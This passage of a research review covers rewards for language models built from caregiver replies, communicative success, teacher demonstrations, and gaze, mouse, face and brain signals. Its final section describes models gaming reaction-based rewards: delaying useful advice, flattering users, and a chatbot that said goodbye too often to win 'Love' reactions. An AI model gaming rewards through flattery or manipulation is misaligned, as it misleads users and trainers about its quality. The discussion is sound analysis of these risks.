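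An earlier study by the same group, *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, found the same split using only clarification requests as feedback. The models produced more grammatical utterances but did no better on tests of grammatical knowledge. They may have become more conservative in what they produce without learning any new rules.

The tests may also measure the wrong improvement. Fourtassi reports that in at least 40% of children's errors a required element is missing, like the "I" in "Need some milk", and that BLiMP and Zorro don't target errors of this kind. Reinforcement learning acts on the sentences a model produces, so it can do little to directly correct a tested structure that the model never produces.

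To check that better scores were possible, Liu and colleagues trained another reward model to recognise grammatical sentences. Optimising against it improved both the generated sentences and the minimal-pair scores. But its training data came from the minimal-pair collections used in BLiMP and Zorro, so this was close to teaching to the test. The result shows that PPO can change these scores, but not whether a reward for good grammar in everyday conversation would do so.

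### Being understood as the reward

Perhaps children learn grammar because it helps them be understood. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 experiment by Lennart Stöpler and colleagues that used successful communication as the reward. One language model, the speaker, read a passage and summarised it. A second, the listener, had to answer a question using only the summary. The speaker got a reward when the listener answered correctly, while the listener's parameters stayed fixed.

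Under a penalty for length, the speaker's messages became telegraphic, and its results on grammar tests didn't improve. This is a sensible response to the reward, because a capable listener can tell what the boy lost from "boy lost dog park", and every "the" adds to the penalty. Caregivers are also good at guessing what children mean, which weakens the link between grammar and being understood. The speaker's omissions even resemble the ones children have to outgrow.

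In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues used a more conversational reward. Their "child" was a model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 725,000 words of parents' speech to babies. Google's Gemini played the parent in 25-turn conversations set in about 200 play situations, and scored each of the child's replies from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand.

The small model's replies became more intelligible and more like real children's speech, but its syntax and knowledge of word meanings didn't consistently improve. Gemini supplied both the reward and the final scores for intelligibility, so that improvement partly reflects the model learning to produce replies that Gemini scores highly. GPT-4's ratings of 125 replies correlated with Gemini's at 0.57. The scoring instructions allowed ungrammatical replies to count as intelligible, which makes the lack of consistent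 progress in grammar less surprising.

### Dialogue, stories and demonstrations

Much of this research comes from BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train language models on amounts of text comparable to what a person hears. In 2025 it had a separate track for learning by interaction. Padovani and colleagues entered a model trained on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, then tried to make it a better conversational partner.

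The researchers first used DPO on 18,000 preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred response was what a child had actually said to a caregiver, and the rejected one was an unrelated utterance with the same number of words. In a second version, a larger language model wrote the preferred responses. They also tried PPO with four rewards, each based on the larger model's answers or on a language model's judgement. The table shows how often the trained models gave a higher probability to the real reply in a new pair, and to the correct sentence in Zorro. Guessing would score 50% on both.

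| Further training | Real reply over a random one | Zorro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| DPO, real children's replies | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| DPO, replies written by a model | 64.9% | 62.7% |
| PPO, same words as the teacher's reply | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| PPO, similar meaning to the teacher's reply | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| PPO, quality score from a language model | 60.6% | 65.2% |
| PPO, probability under the teacher model | 63.7% | 63.7% |

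Real replies helped and model-written ones hardly did, but the test used the same kind of pair as the DPO training. The PPO results are harder to interpret. Three of the rewards compared the model's reply, directly or by rank, with answers from a teacher, and two of those used a single answer. A child can reply to "Where's the kitty?" in many good ways, so a good reply may look nothing like the teacher's. Training was also unstable, and the researchers did not search for the best settings.

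Results were more encouraging for story writing. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write stories from a fixed opening, and an 8-billion-parameter teacher model gave each story separate scores from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined these scores with a bonus for length. After reading 90 million words and then training on a million words of interaction, the model averaged 2.3 out of 9, more than a model that had read 500 million words without interaction. The researchers therefore equate the million words of interaction with 410 million words of ordinary training.

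That exchange rate applies only to the teacher's score, which the model was trained to raise. The million words also exclude the roughly 20 million that the model wrote in its stories. The interaction took 20 hours on a graphics processor, while ordinary training on 900 million words took under 10. Grammar scores hardly changed, but accuracy in tracking objects through a series of events rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, which makes sense if writing coherent stories requires the same skill.

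Feedback was useful only after enough earlier training, and the researchers place the minimum between 20 and 50 million words. A model that had read 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but they still scored close to zero. This need for earlier training resembles the cold-start problem in preference training.

A teacher can instead show the learner a better answer. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024), a student model tried to continue a text, a more advanced model demonstrated a continuation, and the student received a reward based on how advanced its attempt seemed for its stage of training. Students learned words faster with this method, and both the attempts and the demonstrations helped. Students also learned a word faster the more often they had used it in their attempts.

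Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, applied a similar idea to conversation. Their student model, trained on 100 million words, drafted a reply, a teacher wrote a better one, and the two replies formed a preference pair. After five rounds, the better versions of the student wrote dialogues that people judged grammatical and cohesive, but the dialogues still failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence.

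How much the feedback affected grammar is unclear. Two trained versions of the model, which differed mainly in the length of text they could process at once, scored 75.7% and 55.6% on BLiMP. The only untrained model in the comparison scored 70.5%.

Salhan and colleagues also tried matching the teacher's language to the learner by making its vocabulary harder each round. Reversing the order made almost no difference to the final BLiMP score (75.2% with rising difficulty, 75.3% with falling). However, the difficulty followed a fixed schedule, so the teacher never responded to what the student could do.

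BabyLM has since dropped its separate interaction track, but the rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) still allow entrants to use feedback from a teacher model in the English text tracks.

### What a score leaves out

The caregiver rewards record only a reply's *valence* (whether it was encouraging or discouraging), not its words. When a caregiver answers "Need some milk" with "You need some milk?", the child hears how to complete the sentence, but a model trained with PPO gets only a number. Demonstrations restore some of this information, which is one reason to expect a model to learn more per reply from them.

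The child in that exchange also wants milk, so "Hm?" gives them a reason to try again, and they soon find out whether the new sentence worked. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model produces one sentence, gets one score and isn't trying to obtain anything. It also isn't looking at anything with a caregiver, so "He is a turtle" earns the same reward whether or not there is a turtle in the room. A real caregiver would react very differently depending on whether there was one.

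The rewards from the transcripts also ignore the timing of caregivers' replies. *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2022) considers this timing as possible feedback on early speech. A delayed reply may be informative even when its words are friendly. The rewards leave out tone of voice, gesture, gaze and facial expression too.

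Finally, caregivers change how they respond as the child develops. Bala, Heim and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, found that the frequency and complexity of caregivers' feedback on questions and answers changed with age. Cox (2023), in *How Social Contingency Shapes Early Child-Caregiver Interactions*, describes how child and caregiver adapt to each other. A parent might be delighted to hear "want milk" from a one-year-old but correct it in a five-year-old, whereas a fixed reward model gives the phrase the same score throughout training.

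Some simplifications make the model's task easier. The reward model pools replies from many families and gives a steady average, while a child hears one reply at a time from a few people. Feedback was also plentiful. A run that used all 6,000 permitted steps, with 1,024 utterances in each, would have received about 6 million scores. A child who said 2,000 things a day and got a reaction to every one would need more than eight years to collect as many reactions.

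### What null results can show about children

If a reward based on caregivers' replies improves a model's grammar, the replies must contain information that at least one kind of learner can use, though children may not use it. A null result is harder to interpret. The program that scored the replies may have been inaccurate, the training settings may have been poor, or the test may have missed the improvement. Children may also learn from the words of the reply or from a second attempt, and these rewards don't allow for either.

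Liu and colleagues used the same training procedure for every reward, and structure reuse and clarification requests produced gains. The poor results for warmth and topic are therefore unlikely to come from a general failure of the training method. They are reasonable evidence that those two signals, measured in this way, don't teach grammar to a small GPT-2-style model. But they don't show that warmth doesn't help children, who may talk more to someone affectionate or listen to them longer.

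The experiments provide even less evidence about how much of the data gap interaction explains. To measure that, researchers would have to find how much extra text produces the same improvement as the feedback. The storytelling study did this for a teacher's scores, and *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* measured the speed of word learning, but neither made this comparison for grammar. Xu and colleagues found noticeable knowledge of syntax and word meanings after training on parents' speech alone, so at least some of this knowledge doesn't require correction.

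Two kinds of study would make the results easier to apply to children. Liu and colleagues suggest building tests from the errors that children and models make, which would mean pairing "Need some milk" with "I need some milk" instead of testing structures that toddlers rarely attempt. Researchers could also randomly vary how many clarification requests children hear in short play sessions, then check whether those who heard more left out fewer words the following week.

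## Using gaze, mouse movement and other bodily signals

The rewards built from caregivers' replies left out gaze, facial expression and tone of voice, and preference labels do too. Suppose two annotators both choose the practical reply to the panicking presenter, but one read every word of both replies and the other gave up on the warm reply after one line. Their labels are identical, but eye tracking would show the difference.

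A reader's eyes pause on a word for about a third of a second, then jump, often skipping words or going back. Researchers can use these pauses, called *fixations*, to work out which words someone read and where they slowed down. A long pause or a second look may be a sign of confusion, and recordings of brain activity can show a reaction to an error. These signals could help with credit assignment because they point to particular words.

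Bodily signals can't reveal an error that the reader missed. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to study 27 people as they viewed AI-generated text. Their brain responses to false words differed from those to other words only when they recognised that something was wrong.

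Research on gaze uses two kinds of data. *Recorded signals* come from the person judging the response, while *predicted signals* come from another model that estimates from the text alone how people would read it.

### Recording mouse movements and gaze

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected a dataset called IFLLM in a setting fairly close to ordinary chatbot use. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked a topic and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 cases, two language models answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. About ten times a second, the researchers recorded the position of the mouse and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

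The researchers summarised each recording in features, such as how far the worker had read into each answer and how long they spent on it. They used these features to predict the worker's choice with a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. They then ran DPO on the predicted choices with eight language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers out of 10, and the last column shows the average gain over the same models before DPO.

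| Source of the preference labels | Agreement with workers' choices | Gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Prediction from gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Prediction from the mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Prediction from both | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

The accuracy figures for mouse and gaze are probably too high because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they later tested on. Without this selection, the random forest was right 60.7% of the time, and its gain over text fell from about 9 points to 5.

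Even predictions with 64.2% accuracy are weak labels. If the workers' choices are correct, the square rule used earlier implies that it takes about 12 such predictions to match one actual choice, or about 22 at 60.7%. The predictions could still be useful, because a website can record mouse movements on every visit, while few users leave a rating. But the rule applies only if the errors are random, and people may also linger over answers that confuse them.

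Oddly, the workers' actual choices produced a smaller gain than predictions of those choices. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the choices lacked the confidence levels that came with the predictions, which their version of DPO could use. The comparison between text and mouse is fairer because both used that version of DPO.

Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy but lowered the gain after DPO. The researchers suspect that the random forest had fitted noise in the webcam estimates. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance may also have contributed. In a small check with 30 prompts, human judges agreed that DPO using the combined mouse and gaze labels had improved one model's answers. They did not judge the mouse-only version, which had the highest score.

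### Why the mouse helped most on long answers

The answers appeared in boxes of limited size, so workers had to move the mouse into a box and scroll to read a long answer. The mouse position then roughly followed their eyes and showed how far they had read, and people who like an answer tend to finish it. With a short answer the mouse could rest anywhere, and the random forest relied much more on gaze.

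After DPO with the mouse-based labels, scores rose by 0.22 on short answers, 0.39 on medium ones and 0.43 on long ones. Text-based labels also worked better on long answers, so the advantage of mouse-based labels over text-based ones was largest on medium answers. A different page layout could change these results. Phones have no mouse, though an app could record scrolling instead.

The study also had few users. It began with 83 workers, but the researchers removed 24, mostly for poor gaze data or weak summaries of what they had learned. Just 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. Everyone had to calibrate their webcam to at least 70% accuracy, which would exclude people with poor cameras or eyes that are hard to track. The study seems to have split the data by query rather than by worker, so the random forest may have learned the habits of people it was later tested on.

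The signals were much less useful for measuring quality when workers saw one answer at a time, as most chatbot users do. When workers rated single answers from 1 to 5, the features explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings. The features were better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 62.9% accuracy compared with 52.4% from text.

A reward model that needs recordings also can't score an answer nobody has read. It can label answers that users have already seen, but each new round of training requires showing users new answers.

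### Cleaner recordings from a laboratory

For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a dedicated eye tracker instead of webcams. In a laboratory, 24 people read pairs of responses from OpenAssistant, one response at a time, then chose the better of each pair. They spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. If the difference follows a bell curve, picking the response with the shorter reading time per word would identify the preferred one about 58% of the time.

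This seems to contradict IFLLM, where people spent more time on the answers they liked. Both findings could be true, because the preferred responses in the laboratory were longer, so people could spend less time on each word but more time overall. They may also have skimmed the longer responses, in which case the shorter time per word reflects length and not approval. A developer who treats more reading time as a good sign therefore has to choose between time per word and total time, which can give opposite labels.

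The researchers also took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original dataset, not from the choices of the people whose eyes they tracked. The comparison therefore gives some evidence of how people read good and bad responses, but it doesn't test whether a person's gaze predicts their own choice.

The team repeated the analysis with gaze predicted by a model. The differences were generally weaker, and none of the three measures differed significantly on pairs where the readers had agreed. The model had learned from gaze data on just 800 sentences, none of it collected from people comparing chatbot responses.

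### Predicting gaze from the text

Most attempts to use gaze in reward models rely on such predictions, because eye trackers are expensive and, as Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025) point out in *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, gaze data is usually missing when a model is in use. The best-known method is GazeReward, which Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Seeing Eye to AI*:

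1. A gaze predictor, trained earlier on recordings of people reading other texts, estimates how long a reader would look at each token of the prompt and response.
2. A small network converts these estimates into embeddings of the size that the reward model uses.
3. The reward model receives them along with the ordinary text embeddings and trains on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. One version places the gaze embeddings before the text, and another adds the two together.

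With Llama-3-8B, the best gaze versions raised accuracy from 65.5% to 71.5% on OpenAssistant pairs and from 53.3% to 62.4% on HelpSteer2. But the text-only models were very weak. They scored between 41.2% and 50.9% on RewardBench, no better than guessing, and the best gaze version reached 60.5%. WildReward, a reward model of similar size built from users' follow-up messages, scored 86.0. The gaze embeddings may therefore have made up for poor training, and might add little to a well-trained model.

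Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, extended GazeReward. They started from the fact that people also take in words near the one they are looking at. In English, they can take in about 3–4 letters to the left of a fixation and 14–15 to the right. The researchers therefore spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. The share that goes from token $j$ to token $i$ is proportional to

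$$\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with one value of $\sigma$ for tokens to the left and another for those to the right. The reward model learns both values during training. In the setting with the highest accuracy, they averaged 0.80 and 3.47. The next token then gets 96% as much weight as the token being looked at, while the previous one gets only 46%.

Placing gaze embeddings before the text raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 68.4% to 74.7% on OpenAssistant pairs. Summing the gaze and text embeddings raised accuracy only from 70.3% to 71.9%.

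Little of the gain comes from copying the lopsided shape of human attention. With Llama-3-8B, spreading the values equally in both directions gave 74.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for the lopsided spread and 69.2% for no spreading. On HelpSteer2, the model even learned a wider spread to the left. Spreading may have helped mainly by making training more reliable. With Llama-3-8B, the standard deviation of accuracy across six runs was 4.9 points without spreading and 1.3 points with it.

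*Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) also used predicted gaze to divide a response's single reward among its tokens. Training converged faster, and performance stayed the same or improved slightly. The method addresses the credit assignment problem, but people also look longer at rare or difficult words, which may not be the ones that made a response good.

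### What predicted gaze can add

Predicted gaze contains no information about the particular person who judged the response. The predictor computes it from the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, so we can write it as $g(x,y)$. Anyone who knows the text and the predictor can already calculate it, which means that

$$P\big(\text{choice} \,|\, x, y_1, y_2, g(x,y_1), g(x,y_2)\big) = P\big(\text{choice} \,|\, x, y_1, y_2\big)$$

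The predicted gaze would be the same for an annotator who read the presenter's replies carefully and one who skimmed them. A reward model that made ideal use of the text would gain nothing from the predicted gaze.

Real reward models are far from ideal, so predicted gaze can still help in two ways. The gaze predictor may have learned something useful from the human gaze data it was trained on, such as which words readers find difficult. Alternatively, the extra inputs may happen to make the reward model easier to train, regardless of their values. Both are legitimate ways to improve a reward model, but only the first depends on how people read.

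Comparing GazeReward with a text-only model can't separate these explanations. The most useful control would shuffle the predicted reading times among the tokens of each response. This keeps the architecture, the number of inputs and the values the same, but removes the match between each word and its reading time. A second control would replace the reading times with each word's length and rarity, which largely determine how long people look at it.

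| Result | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|
| Shuffled values work as well as predicted gaze | The extra inputs make training easier |
| Shuffled values do worse, but length and rarity work as well | Simple facts about words, available without eye tracking |
| Predicted gaze beats both | Something the predictor learned from readers |

The extension's main results compare gaze spread over neighbouring words with gaze that hasn't been spread, so they don't answer this question. In any test, researchers should also tune the text-only model just as carefully.

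Recorded gaze needs a different control because it could contain information about the reader. Researchers could swap the recordings of two people who read the same pair. If a person's own gaze predicts their choice better than the other person's gaze does, it must contain information about that person that the text doesn't. Researchers could run a small version of this test on the laboratory dataset, in which up to three people read each pair, using the readers' own choices.

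### Faces, voices and brain recordings

Researchers have mostly used facial expressions as rewards for training robots and game agents. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot learned significantly faster when its reward included a person's facial expressions as well as success at the task. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) presents a method that learns to map facial features directly to reward values, without first identifying the emotion.

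For language models, the evidence is much thinner. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) includes a student's facial expression in the prompt, which can change the tutor's next reply but doesn't train the model. EMPATHIC lists tone of voice as a possible signal, but there seems to be no published test of it as a reward for a language model.

Researchers have also used brain recordings mainly to train robots and game agents. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) describes the signal they have used most, the *error-related potential*, a change in the brain's electrical activity when someone perceives an error. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, instead used infrared light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. They had recordings of 21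 people who watched or controlled a simulated robot picking up a cube. A decoder used these recordings to estimate whether each of the robot's actions was close to the best available.

Adding this estimate to the robot's reward had little or no effect. Using it to adjust the robot's predictions of how much future reward each action would bring made learning clearly faster, but only when the researchers introduced the brain data early in training. When they deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the gain shrank as the errors increased. This is good evidence that the gain depended on the decoder's accuracy and not just on the added components. The shuffling test would check the same thing for gaze.

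The decoder's labels came from a near-optimal robot controller, so the experiment doesn't show that the decoder detected what people thought of the robot. Timing would also be a problem for text, because the decoder used 4-second windows and someone reading 240 words a minute reads 16 words in that time.

The experiment most like using a chatbot is Zhang, Shen and colleagues' *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026). Ten people looked at AI-generated images and said whether they were satisfied, and a decoder learned to predict their answers from their EEG. It was right 80.7% of the time, after the researchers excluded images that people rated inconsistently. Whenever the decoder predicted dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and an image generator produced a new image, up to five times. The share of GPT-4o's images that users found satisfactory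 rose from 65% to 92%.

This system adjusts the output during use and doesn't train either model. It is also unclear how much the brain signal contributed. If new images were no better than the first ones, a decoder with 80% accuracy on both satisfying and unsatisfying images could raise satisfaction from 65% to about 88% just by rejecting bad ones. But rewriting the prompt could also improve the images without any EEG. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their system with one that rewrote prompts just as often but at random.

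### Can training reproduce these cues?

A person talking to the presenter would use the rest of the conversation to interpret a frown, and could ask about it, but a reward model has to assign it a number. The frown might mean that the advice is bad, that it is good but unwelcome, or that the presenter has just remembered tomorrow's talk. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting* cites a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues on the challenges of inferring emotions from facial movements. The two gaze datasets showed that reading time is ambiguous too.

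These signals also vary widely between people. Some IFLLM workers read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and others barely read the answers. Workers also read the left answer faster than the right one. In the EEG study, decoding remained limited without calibration for each person. A system trained on average reactions could misread anyone who reads slowly, has an unusual gaze or shows little facial expression. Calibration would reduce this problem, but it requires more data from each user. The effort may be worthwhile for people who can't easily speak or type, whom Zhang and colleagues had in mind when they designed their system.

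Consent is harder to obtain for these signals than for a thumbs-up, which a user gives deliberately. Few people control where their eyes pause, and a long pause on a sentence about panic attacks could reveal something about the reader's health. The IFLLM workers agreed to the recording, and the researchers stored no video and removed worker IDs, but Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track users without consent. Mouse movements are a particular concern because a website can record them without asking for camera access. Predicted gaze avoids the problem for chatbot users only because it contains no information about them.

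Training on reactions also gives a model an incentive to produce them. If the reward rises when people read to the end, the model can learn to put the useful advice last. If it rises when they smile, jokes and flattery may score higher than telling the presenter to rehearse. This can happen even when the reaction is a deliberate click, as with the chatbot that learned to attract "Love" reactions by saying goodbye too often. Users would find it harder to withhold an involuntary reaction than a click.

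IFLLM shows no clear sign of this. The models trained on mouse-based labels gave shorter answers, averaging 203 words instead of 229 by the study's measure of length. But they were trained for only one round on a few hundred pairs, and not on reactions to their own answers. It would be safer to use these signals to decide when to ask a question. If the presenter scrolls back to the same sentence three times, the chatbot could ask whether it was unclear, and the presenter's answer would be feedback they chose to give.
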